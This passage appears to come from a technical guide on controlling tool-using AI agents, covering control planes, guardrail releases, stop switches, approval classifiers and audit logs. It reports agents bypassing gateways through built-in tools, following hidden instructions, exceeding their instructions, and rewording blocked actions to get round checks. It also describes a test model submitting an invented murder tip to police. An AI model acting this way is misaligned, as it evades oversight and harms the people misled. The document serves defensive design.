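- an adversarial pool of attacks and difficult borderline cases
- a production pool sampled from live traffic.

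The snapshot must meet thresholds fixed in advance for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. It must pass on each of the three pools, so a strong average cannot make up for a failure on one. The test pools exclude the examples that prompted the change, near-duplicates of them, and other messages from the same attack campaign. Otherwise the new version could pass by fitting cases its writers had already seen.

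Production examples come without correct answers. A stronger model labels them without access to the guardrail's decision, and reviewers settle the cases where the two disagree. Reviewers also check a sample of the agreements, because both models can make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues warn against treating an alert, or a disagreement between the old and new versions of the guardrail, as an error in itself. If the new version blocks twice as many messages, it may be worse, or there may have been an attack that day.

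After a human reviewer approves the snapshot, it runs on a sample of live traffic without affecting users. It then makes real decisions for a limited share of traffic before it takes over all of it. If a problem appears, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot. Restoring a snapshot is quick because it is a configuration file and requires no new software. Pal and colleagues report that in production the system wrongly blocks fewer than 1 per cent of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2 per cent. The system checks only the user's message and the final answer, so it would not stop a forbidden tool call in between.

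The travel company could copy this process, but its limited rollout would reveal much more about false alarms than about missed violations. With 5 per cent of traffic, the new version would handle 25,000 requests a day. If its false-alarm rate doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, daily blocks would rise from about 250 to 500, which staff would notice within a day. The same traffic would contain only two or three violations a day. If detection fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the classifier would catch roughly one fewer violation a day, and staff could need weeks to distinguish that from chance. The company therefore has to measure detection on its adversarial pool before the rollout begins.

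## Running a control plane for many agents

Uber's release process moves one guardrail to a new version. A company with many agents has to update every rule this way, often at many enforcement points at once. Suppose the travel company now has 40 agents that six teams built with three frameworks. Their tool calls pass through several gateways and a payment service that runs on ten servers. If every team and server kept its own refund rule, nobody could state the company's refund limit with confidence or stop all 40 agents quickly. A control plane keeps one authoritative copy of each rule and distributes it to the enforcement points.

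### What the control plane holds

- **A registry of agents and tools**, with an owner for each. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that its teams had built hundreds of one-off connections to them before the company set up a shared gateway and registry.
- **Identities and grants.** An identity establishes which agent is calling, and a grant lists what that agent may do.
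- **Rules**, each with a version number.
- **Approvals**: who may approve which actions, and which approvals they have given.
- **Stop switches**: the current status of every agent and tool.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), written on behalf of the company APort, presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification that puts several of these into one signed file per agent. The example passport lets a research agent fetch web pages, read files and charge payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. It also records that the agent is "active". Before each tool call, the decision point checks that the status is active, that the passport lists this kind of action, that a current set of rules exists for it, and that the call's arguments are within the limits. If any check fails, the decision point denies the call and gives a reason code. The rules are separate from the passport, so the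 company running the agents can raise one agent's limit without rewriting the refund rule for all of them.

### Knowing who is asking

Grants are only useful if the enforcement point can tell who is behind a call, and this gets harder when agents delegate to each other. Mathew, Borole and Huang (2026), in *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents*, describe the problem at Uber. An engineer asks one agent about an alert. That agent passes the task to a second, which finds that the alert is misconfigured and passes the repair to a third. The third agent proposes a code change that doesn't identify the engineer who started the work.

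Uber's solution is a central token service. Before an agent calls another agent or a tool, it requests a token for that one destination. The service checks the registry to confirm that this agent may run on this machine, then issues a token that expires within minutes. The token lists the whole chain, from the engineer through each agent, so Uber's tool gateway can apply rules to the person and the agent together. At the travel company, if a trip-planning agent sent a request to a refund agent, the gateway could still check that the booking belongs to the customer who started the conversation.

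Thousands of Uber's agents use the system. By Uber's measurements, 99 per cent of token exchanges take less than 40 milliseconds. The company considered a proxy between agents, but built the exchange into its development kit because the agent's own software holds the context that the token has to carry. But this means older agents have to migrate, and any that haven't can break the chain. Mathew and colleagues give no figures for wrongly denied calls or violations stopped, so their account is good evidence that the design can handle heavy traffic but weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

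A chain of agents also needs a way to verify the user's messages that start it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that requires a signature on every user message. The signature covers the user, the session, the content, the time and a single-use number, so nobody can replay an old message. Each tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the rules for the person who sent it. Text in a document such as "the owner has approved this" therefore gives the agent no extra authority.

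aiAuthZ keeps the rules, the signing keys and the passwords for tools on a separate machine to which the agent has no credentials. As with NVIDIA's OpenShell, the agent never holds a real password. The separation addresses the weakness of a gate on the agent's own machine, which Taneja and Weber conceded for theirs. But the gateway controls only the calls that reach it. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those and never consulted the gateway.

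Kodathala ran nine scenarios, based on recorded agent failures, against the full design and a version that checked arguments but not users. The full design blocked all nine, and the reduced version blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner could legitimately use, so only the user's identity distinguished the impostor from the owner. Identity checks do not help when the agent follows hidden instructions in the customer's own session, because it then has the customer's real authority. On a banking benchmark, a list of known payees stopped seven payments and other changes that attackers wanted, but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

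### One rule change, from author to enforcement point

The travel company requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above 500 euros and wants to lower the threshold to 300. The change goes through five steps.

1. **Write.** The head of customer service describes the change and an engineer turns it into a rule. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that can draft a Cedar rule from plain English. It checks the draft against the tool's definition and uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy. People still have to read the result. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may issue refunds if the amount is "< 500", which excludes a refund of exactly $500. A manager who asked for refunds "up to 500" would probably have meant to include it.
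2. **Test.** The engineer runs the permitted and forbidden cases, then replays last month's refunds. Suppose 600 refunds a day fall between 300 and 500 euros. At two minutes each, the new threshold would take 20 hours of supervisors' time a day, and the company may prefer 400.
3. **Sign.** A second person approves the text. The control plane numbers it version 18 and signs it. Payment servers accept only signed rules with a higher number than the version they hold. Otherwise someone could reinstall version 17, which also has a valid signature.
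4. **Distribute.** One server receives the rule first and the others follow over a few hours. Each server checks the signature, loads the rule, runs some test calls and reports its version.
5. **Confirm.** The control plane lists the servers that have not reported version 18. After a deadline, they must refuse refunds above 300 euros.

As in *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which describes a control plane for agents of different makes, the change touches no agent's code, model or prompt.

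Gradual distribution matters even for a single number, as an outage at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025 shows. Google had added new code to Service Control, which checks quotas and policies for its cloud customers, and had released it region by region. The faulty part never ran during that release because no policy yet triggered it. Then a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, according to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025). Releasing the code gradually did not prevent the outage because the policy data was not released gradually too. A company should also reject rules with missing fields before they leave the control plane.

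A gradual release takes several hours, which is too long to leave a dangerous gap open. The company can first use a stop switch to suspend refunds above 300 euros immediately, then distribute the new rule at the normal pace.

### When some enforcement points run the old version

Suppose two of the ten payment servers don't receive version 18 for four hours. If the 600 affected refunds arrive evenly, about 25 an hour, the old servers handle a fifth of the 100 that arrive in that time, so 20 refunds go out without going to a supervisor. The real number could be higher because an agent refused by one server may retry and reach an old one. Delays matter less when the company loosens a rule, since the old servers then only send some cases to a supervisor unnecessarily.

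Permissions can also become outdated after the decision point issues them. A refund of 450 euros might pass under version 17 of the policy at 10:59, wait in a queue, and reach the bank at 11:05, when version 18 is in force. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tie each permission to a policy version, which their software checks just before the action runs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes stamping each permission with the number of the current "epoch", which rises whenever the agent's authority changes. In a test, the gateway rejected a permission from epoch 1 after the system moved to epoch 2. An unrelated change did not start a new epoch, which matters because otherwise every small edit would cancel all approvals in progress.

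Some changes have to happen in a particular order. Suppose version 19 forbids refunds with the reason "suspected fraud", but some harnesses do not yet send a reason. Because Cedar skips rules that produce errors, refunds from those harnesses could go through unchecked. The company should update the harnesses before the rule.

### Central decisions or local engines

The control plane can make every decision itself, or it can send rules to local engines that decide beside each enforcement point.

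| | Central decision service | Local engines with central rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A network trip for every check | Usually very short, but it depends on how the engine runs |
| If the centre is down | No decisions, so every tool fails open or closed | Checks continue under the last rules; new rules and stop orders do not arrive |
| Consistency | Every agent gets the new rule at once | Versions differ during a rollout |
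| Shared totals, such as a daily refund limit | The service can keep the total | A separate shared counter has to keep it |

The published speeds come from the makers and measure different things. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for an Open Agent Passport decision. Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds for aiAuthZ, but this excludes the network trip to the gateway. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* reports that its Agent Governance Toolkit takes under 0.1 milliseconds to evaluate the rules, but that a checked exchange between agents on different machines takes 5 to 50. Local checks can also be slow. Taneja and Weber's gate takes a median of 67.6 milliseconds on the agent's own machine, almost all of it spent starting a new process and communicating with it.

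For most agents, these differences matter little. Kodathala's model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so a 53-millisecond check after each one would add between 0.4 and 5 per cent. Trying to save this time can create security gaps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit systems that skip checks on minor calls or reuse an earlier decision without checking the new context. Outages and consistency are better reasons for choosing one design over another. The travel company should use local engines except where a rule needs a shared total.

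Microsoft's toolkit fits this arrangement because its rule engine works without a network connection. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists seven packages, including the rule engine, cryptographic identities for agents, approvals that need several people, and an emergency stop switch. The Agent Control Specification later became another module. Companies can install the packages separately.

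Microsoft's list of the toolkit's limits is especially relevant to a company with mixed frameworks. Agents built with the Python and .NET versions have identifiers beginning "did:mesh", while those built with TypeScript, Rust or Go begin "did:agentmesh". A rule written for one form does not match the other, so a ban that works for the Python agents could miss a TypeScript agent that does the same job. Microsoft planned to unify the two in version 4. The toolkit also does not withdraw a password when an agent moves to a task that doesn't need it.

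The consultancy Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* recommends a limited trial. It notes that the packages are still in public preview, that version 4 merged 45 Python packages into five, and that outside testers published 15 ways around the controls. It adds that changing a rule means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result, so compliance staff depend on engineers for every change. This dependence is a sensible reason to decide who owns each rule before choosing a product.

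### Choosing a fail mode for each tool

The Open Agent Passport is fail-closed by default, so it denies any call it cannot check. Operators can make it fail-open during development or migration, and the log records that they did. Microsoft's toolkit denies an action if the evaluation fails with an error, but it allows everything if no rules are loaded, and its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". The travel company should therefore treat missing rules as a failed check, and choose fail-closed or fail-open for each tool.

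| Tool | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a booking | Fail-open | The booking system still checks that the booking belongs to the customer |
| Cancel a booking | Fail-closed | The seat may be gone by the time anyone notices; staff can record the time of the request so that the customer does not miss a deadline |
| Issue a refund | Fail-closed | The company can pay tomorrow, but it may not get a wrong payment back |
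| Send an email | Fail-closed | Nobody can recall an email; the company can still send a standard notice that the agent did not write |
| Run Python | Fail-closed | The code could attempt almost anything the sandbox permits |

So much caution is justified because an attacker could choose when the checks fail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how someone could overload the checks by provoking many borderline calls, and if refunds fail open, the attacker could use this to get money out efficiently. Accidents alone would not justify the caution, since with 50 violations a day, an hour without checks would let through about two. Failing open makes more sense where the worst outcome is mild. After its outage, Google planned to isolate the functions of Service Control and make them fail open, according to the report that Ventrata reproduced on its status page. A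 quota check mainly protects capacity, so a short gap in checking may do less harm than an outage for every customer.

### Stop switches

The company needs to be able to stop one run, one agent, one tool or the whole fleet. The simplest reliable method is to change the status in the control plane and have every enforcement point refuse the affected calls. This works whatever the model is doing, but only once the new status reaches those points. If a gateway accepts tokens for five minutes without checking the status again, a stopped agent can keep acting for that long.

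The pause and cancel buttons in agent frameworks are a poor substitute for a control plane. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks with small programs that used no model, so that only the framework's behaviour could affect the result. Five of the six can pause an action for approval, but all five still ran other actions proposed in the same step. For example, if an agent proposes a cancellation and a refund together and only the cancellation needs approval, the refund goes ahead while the cancellation waits. A supervisor who then rejects the whole step is too late to stop the refund. Khan also found actions that finished after the framework had reported a timeout, and actions that ran twice when a paused run resumed.

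In tests designed to provoke the fault, live models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, models made changes one at a time and did not trigger the fault, though hidden instructions could make them trigger it. A model update might also expose the fault if the new model tends to propose several actions together. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that holds every action until a person approves or rejects it. The gate cancels rejected actions and refuses duplicates. When every action passed through it, the gate blocked all the faults he had measured and, by his own measurement, added about 1 millisecond per change.

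### Human approval as the result of a rule

A rule should determine when a case goes to a person, because an agent that decides for itself when to ask can fail to ask. In Dogwood, AWS's language for rules about earlier events, the travel company could require a recorded approval before any refund above 300 euros. The gateway would then block the refund until it found the approval, whether or not the agent had asked for one. The rule also determines how many cases people see, and Anthropic's figures suggest this number matters a great deal.

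Claude Code used to ask its users before most commands. They approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this does not prove carelessness. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the decline is a more useful finding than the exact rates, which may not carry over. A supervisor at the travel company who spent two minutes on each refund would reach 50 in less than two hours.

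Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want something different, but they evidently read the plans. The travel company could likewise ask a supervisor to review a whole case instead of each tool call, with the booking, the earlier refunds and the proposed outcome on one screen.

In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier the default replacement for many of these requests. Fixed permission rules still run first, and file reads skip the classifier. For other actions, a quick check flags anything suspicious and a slower one reasons about what was flagged. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to justify its actions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

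The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports worse results for an earlier version. That version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and the travel company should keep it for large refunds.

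Companies also have to decide when an agent's record is good enough to let it act without approval. Ten approvals without a problem are weak evidence. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent that fails in 25.9 per cent of cases would still have a 5 per cent chance of ten clean results (0.741^10 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 approvals without a problem. The approvals count as evidence only if the reviewers would have noticed a mistake. In Taneja and Weber's system, 13 of the 33 classes of action need approval however good the agent's record is.

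### Two objections to a control plane

A control plane concentrates risk. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes explains that when Google's policy service failed, the services that depended on it could not authorise requests. This risk is serious when every call has to consult a central service. Distributing the rules to local engines makes it much smaller, because agents can keep working under the last valid version while the centre is down.

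Local engines do not help if an attacker takes over the control plane, since one signed rule could then remove the refund limit everywhere. Kodathala acknowledges that a fully compromised gateway defeats the design of aiAuthZ. The travel company can require two people with separate keys to sign any rule that loosens a limit. It can also have the payment service enforce a maximum refund, which the control plane cannot raise. With those precautions, a control plane seems safer than 40 separately maintained sets of rules, which nobody could correct quickly in an emergency.

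The other objection is that a vendor should not certify its own agents. Anthropic makes both Claude and the classifier that checks it, and it also produced most of the measurements above. Microsoft's toolkit includes a package that grades compliance, and the 53-millisecond figure for the Open Agent Passport comes from its maker. Vendors have the best access to their own systems, though, and outsiders can make vendors' tests more credible. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier and then tested an improved version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier one had missed. But Anthropic commissioned that work and published the result.

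Buying the control plane from a different company would not remove the conflict of interest, because that company also wants its product to pass. Microsoft has said it wants to hand its toolkit to an independent foundation, but Rubinlake found that it had not yet done so. The travel company can use a vendor's engine and still run its own acceptance tests. It should write its rules in an open language such as Rego or Cedar, so that it can run them on another vendor's engine and compare the verdicts. It should also keep control of the tests in which its engineers attempt forbidden refunds by every route, and judge the results from its own payment records, which no vendor's dashboard can change.

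## Deciding what the log must contain and who reads it

Suppose that in January the travel company's finance department asks about a 420-euro refund that the agent paid in early December. The threshold above which refunds needed a supervisor's approval had dropped from 500 euros to 300 that week. To answer, someone has to establish what the agent did, what happened just before, whether the payment broke the rule in force at that moment, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the records since.

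In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) turn these five questions into five properties of a log. They argue that all five are necessary because a log can fail on any one while doing well on the other four.

| Property | Question | How a refund record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The entry names the refund function but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log has the payment but not the larger refund that the gate blocked a moment earlier |
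| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The entry lacks the booking price, so nobody can compare the two |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The entry names the refund agent but not the agent that passed it the request |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can edit the entry without leaving a trace |

Most of the properties have two measures, because a single measure can miss a serious gap. For actions, the first is the share of relevant actions that have a log entry, and the second is the share of necessary fields that those entries contain. A log that lists every refund by function name alone scores 100 per cent on the first and close to zero on the second. Integrity has four levels, which in ascending order are no protection, append-only logs, hash-chained logs and digitally signed logs.

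### One missing field

Checking a rule against a log can have three outcomes: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a field the rule needs is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, the rule is undecidable, however many other events the log contains.

For example, checking that refunds on a booking do not exceed its price requires the booking number, the refund amount, the price and any earlier refunds. If the log format has no field for earlier refunds, nobody can use the log to check any of the company's refunds against this rule. The payment database might still supply the missing figure, but only if it can reproduce the total at the time the agent acted.

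The proof takes a few lines, and Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep. It is useful mainly for designing the log. The company first writes its rules, then lists the fields needed to check each one and logs all those fields. It can then work out what share of its rules it can check from the log. For the airline policy that Kang and colleagues classified, a log without the conversation would be enough to check at most 24 of the 43 requirements.

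That share gives every rule the same weight, so a log could score 95 per cent and still lack the data needed to check the refund limit. The result also covers only rules that a program can check. Checking a rule such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer" requires judgement even with a perfect record.

### The evidence on current systems

Nian and colleagues support their case with three separate studies, all of which use tools that members of the team built.

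The first paper examines whether public agent software is ready for audits. A program that inspects source code without running it scanned six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These are security weaknesses and, as the paper notes, only indirect evidence about logs. The count may also be too high, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner reported 680 findings in the personal assistant OpenClaw, then classified 615 of them as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its plug-ins wide privileges. The scan makes it plausible that many projects would fail an audit, but it doesn't measure how many.

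The second study tested whether thorough logging slows an agent down. Its Aegis software intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules, and writes a signed record of the arguments, the output and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were under about 23 milliseconds. These delays are negligible next to the time a model call takes, so speed is a poor reason to log less. Aegis also blocked all 48 prepared attacks, but it wrongly blocked 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. If the travel company's 500,000 daily requests took two tool calls each, that rate would mean 12,000 wrong blocks a day. The company could copy the logging but keep its own rules.

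The third study covers the case where the logs are gone and only the agents' final text is left. Each agent's choice of words carries a hidden statistical signal, which an auditor with the right keys can use to work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. On a separate measure of identifying agents, after all agent identifiers were removed, it scored only 21 to 24 per cent. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right about that often, but rival methods scored at most 4 per cent, which suggests that the measure is stricter than a simple count of correct guesses. The method also requires control over how the model picks its words, which a company that rents a model usually lacks, and it can't recover details that nobody wrote down, such as a refund amount.

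No system in the paper has gone through a complete audit, from a real violation to a verdict. But the argument about missing fields does not depend on these studies, and it is the part the travel company can use straight away.

### A log record for one refund

In the December case, the agent proposed the refund at 10:59, the rule sent it to a supervisor, and the payment went out at 11:04. The log should have a separate entry for the proposal, the escalation, the approval and the payment, all with the same run number. The last entry could look like this:

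| Field | Example | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and event | Run 88231, event 7 | Puts the steps in order and links them to the payment service's own records |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 11:04:32 UTC | Fixes which rules and permissions were in force |
| Phase | Payment after approval | Separates a first attempt from a retry |
| Request chain | Customer C-5520, service agent, refund function | Shows on whose behalf the agent acted |
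| Model | Exact version reported by the provider, plus the versions of the prompt and tool descriptions | Lets staff compare behaviour before and after a model update |
| Function and arguments | Refund; booking K17; 420.00 euros; original card | Records the action itself |
| Facts used by the check | Price 420.00; earlier refunds 0.00; flight cancelled by the airline | Lets an auditor recompute the verdict |
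| Rule and version | Refund approval, version 18 | Explains why 420 euros needed a supervisor |
| Classifier | Version 6; score 0.12; threshold 0.5 | Shows whether a score affected the outcome |
| Verdict | Escalate at 10:59:02; allow at 11:04:31 | Records the decision and any change to it |
| Approval | Grant A-907 by supervisor S-14, for booking K17 and 420.00 euros, at 11:03:50 | Ties the approval to this refund |
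| Result | Payment P-66102; 420.00 euros | Confirms what happened after the verdict |

Companies are likely to forget to log the facts the check used. Without them, an auditor can confirm that the gate approved the refund but not that the approval was correct. The model version is also easy to omit, because a product name such as "the customer-service model" can stay the same when the provider changes the underlying model.

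Logging blocked attempts matters as much as logging payments. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then changes the text and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a successful attempt to get around the check.

The record leaves out the model's reasoning. Nian and colleagues ask for a record of tool calls, approvals, delegations and similar events, not of the model's internal states. A model's explanation may help an engineer find a fault, but whether a refund followed the rule depends only on the amount and the approval. The company does need the conversation to check rules such as "get an explicit yes", but it can store the conversation separately and put a reference to it in the log.

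### A logged confirmation that was not an authorisation

The approval field needs more care than the others. Zhao (2026) shows why in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, using a hypothetical teaching case. A firm's agent summarises a folder of documents and emails them, and the firm tells its clients that "a person approves every external email".

Nobody can check that statement because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or any records. Zhao requires four things to be specified before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm's revised statement is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server.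 The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's digital fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email was sent. The revised statement is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments.

Three programs write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs each grant, and the mail gateway logs each delivery and computes the fingerprint of each attachment.

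| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Refers to grant g-5531 | The user approved that grant three seconds before the agent's entry | Delivered; recipient and fingerprint match | Complies |
| tx-23 | The user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window; no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered to press@example.net | Violates P-7 |
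| tx-31 | No grant and no reference number | Lost for that hour | Not decisive | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account, which others may share | Undecidable |

The second email is enough to disprove the firm's claim about March, but proving it would require a matching grant for every email in the gateway's log.

A quick reader of the agent's log would probably have passed the second email, since the log contains a confirmation with a user's name and a time. But the agent's own interface wrote that entry. Zhao compares two possible histories. In one, the user approved sending this attachment to this address. In the other, nobody did, but the interface logged a confirmation anyway. The agent's log is identical in both, so no check of that log alone can establish the approval. The server's log differs between the two because the agent's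 team can't write to it.

The email may be a violation only because of how P-7 defines one. A firm is free to choose a policy that accepts a click in the chat window, which might have permitted the same email. But the firm's claim would then rest on reports from the system it is supposed to control, and a client who knew this might give it little weight. The finding also doesn't show whether the user wanted the email sent or who is legally responsible. Even a valid grant would not show that the user had understood the attachment.

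At the travel company, the approval service should therefore write grant A-907, which records the booking and the amount, and the payment service should check the grant before it pays. The harness can log the supervisor's click, but that entry alone should not release money. Under P-7, one grant can cover a batch of documents for one recipient. The company could also let one grant cover a list of refunds, so stricter records don't have to mean more clicks for supervisors.

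### What the EU AI Act and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as Zhao quotes it, requires "high-risk" systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Under the text adopted in 2024, they must be able to record events relevant to finding risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitoring by the provider after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. The article lists specific fields for only one use, the identification of people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Anyone building another kind of high-risk system has to decide which fields serve those purposes.

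In the 2024 text, Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Each must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Keeping logs is not enough to comply with Article 26, which also requires the deployer to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

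An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Zhao, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product law listed in Annex I. Papers written before the change usually give the date as August 2026. An agent that handles refunds is probably not high-risk, but an agent that the travel company used to rank job applicants would come under Annex III.

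Several standards bodies are drafting more detailed guidance, and Zhao compared the drafts available in September 2026. One, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, covers identity and authorisation for agents. It requires audit records in which tampering leaves evidence, with at least seven fields. Under the draft, a confirmation in a local interface is not an authorisation by itself and has to be tied to a grant. The seven fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, so the travel company's log would contain "refund" without "420 euros". By the result on missing fields, no rule about amounts could then be decided from the log, so the company should treat the seven fields as a starting point. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

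The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant drafts. The July 2026 draft offers templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval gate or a rule version, even though these determine what an agent can do. The August draft, on evaluation, warns that benchmarks often measure a proxy for the quality of interest. Two logging standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were close to approval in September. The travel company would benefit from storing its fields under clear names in an open format, so that it can map them to whichever standard is adopted.

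### Personal data and deletion

A log that can settle disputes holds a lot of personal data. The refund record points to a customer, her trip and her payment card, and the conversation may mention an illness. Nian and colleagues admit that detailed audit records can conflict with the principle in EU data protection law that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. They suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but haven't established which of these would leave a log good enough for an audit.

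The result on missing fields also shows what the company can leave out of the log. If no rule refers to the customer's name, the company can log a code such as C-5520 and keep the name in a separate table with tighter access. Zhao similarly recommends that a second record, such as a mail gateway's, hold only the fields that the decision rule needs.

Deletion is harder because each entry in a hash-chained log contains a fingerprint of the one before, so removing an old entry breaks the chain. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, avoids this by keeping personal content in encrypted columns that the chain doesn't cover. The chain covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content. When the retention period ends, the software empties the encrypted columns, keeps the row, and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still verifies, and an auditor can still confirm what the gateway decided and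 when.

Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", but the term usually means destroying the key and leaving the encrypted data in place. The travel company could encrypt the personal fields of each customer's records with a separate key. Destroying a customer's key would make every copy of her data unreadable, including those on backup tapes, without the company having to rewrite the tapes. The method fails if a copy of the key survives, so the keys need their own storage with short-lived backups.

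Fingerprints can undo either method. If the log keeps an ordinary fingerprint of a six-character booking code, a modern graphics processor can compute the fingerprints of all of the roughly 2.2 billion possible codes in seconds and find the match. The company should mix a secret value into each fingerprint and destroy that value together with the key. It should also ask its data protection officer whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure for the data in question.

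Erasing a conversation also limits audits, because auditors can no longer tell whether the system followed the rules that depend on it in that case. The company could keep the amounts, rule versions, verdicts and approvals for as long as a customer or a tax office can dispute a refund, and delete the conversations sooner. Staff should be able to suspend deletion for a case under investigation. The company still has to keep conversations for longer than problems usually take to surface, which can be a surprisingly long time.

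### The police tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. During an automated test, the model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about the murder and had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's account, the model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

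Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported that the company told the police on 7 October, so the people affected waited 81 days. The police then found the tip in the website's records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that it had ended up as spam and never reached an investigator. The police called the delay unacceptable.

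Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers several kinds of behaviour, including models submitting other sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that the known cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. That judgement seems fair for this tip, but only because a spam filter happened to catch it.

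The log contained enough for Anthropic to reconstruct the model's exact words months later. Nian and colleagues measure delay from the violation to the earliest moment when the record could reveal it. Given a rule against submitting forms to outside websites, a program could have found this entry the same night, so the delay by their formal definition would be close to zero. That definition leaves out the other 72 days, which passed because nobody looked at the log.

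Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. A program can easily detect that a model has submitted a form, but deciding whether a false tip is destructive takes judgement. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

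### Who reads the log, and how soon

People can't read every request. If a reviewer at the travel company spent one minute on each, a day's log would take more than 8,000 hours. Random sampling also works poorly for finding rare violations. With 50 violations in 500,000 requests, a sample of 500 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing even one, and reading that sample would take 25 hours at three minutes per request.

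Most of the reading therefore has to be automatic. Every night, a program can recompute each verdict from the logged facts and the rule version that should have applied. This would have caught the 20 refunds that went out without approval while two payment servers still ran the old rule. The program should also list every action that went ahead while a check was down and every undecidable case, since each undecidable case points to a field or record that the company needs to fix.

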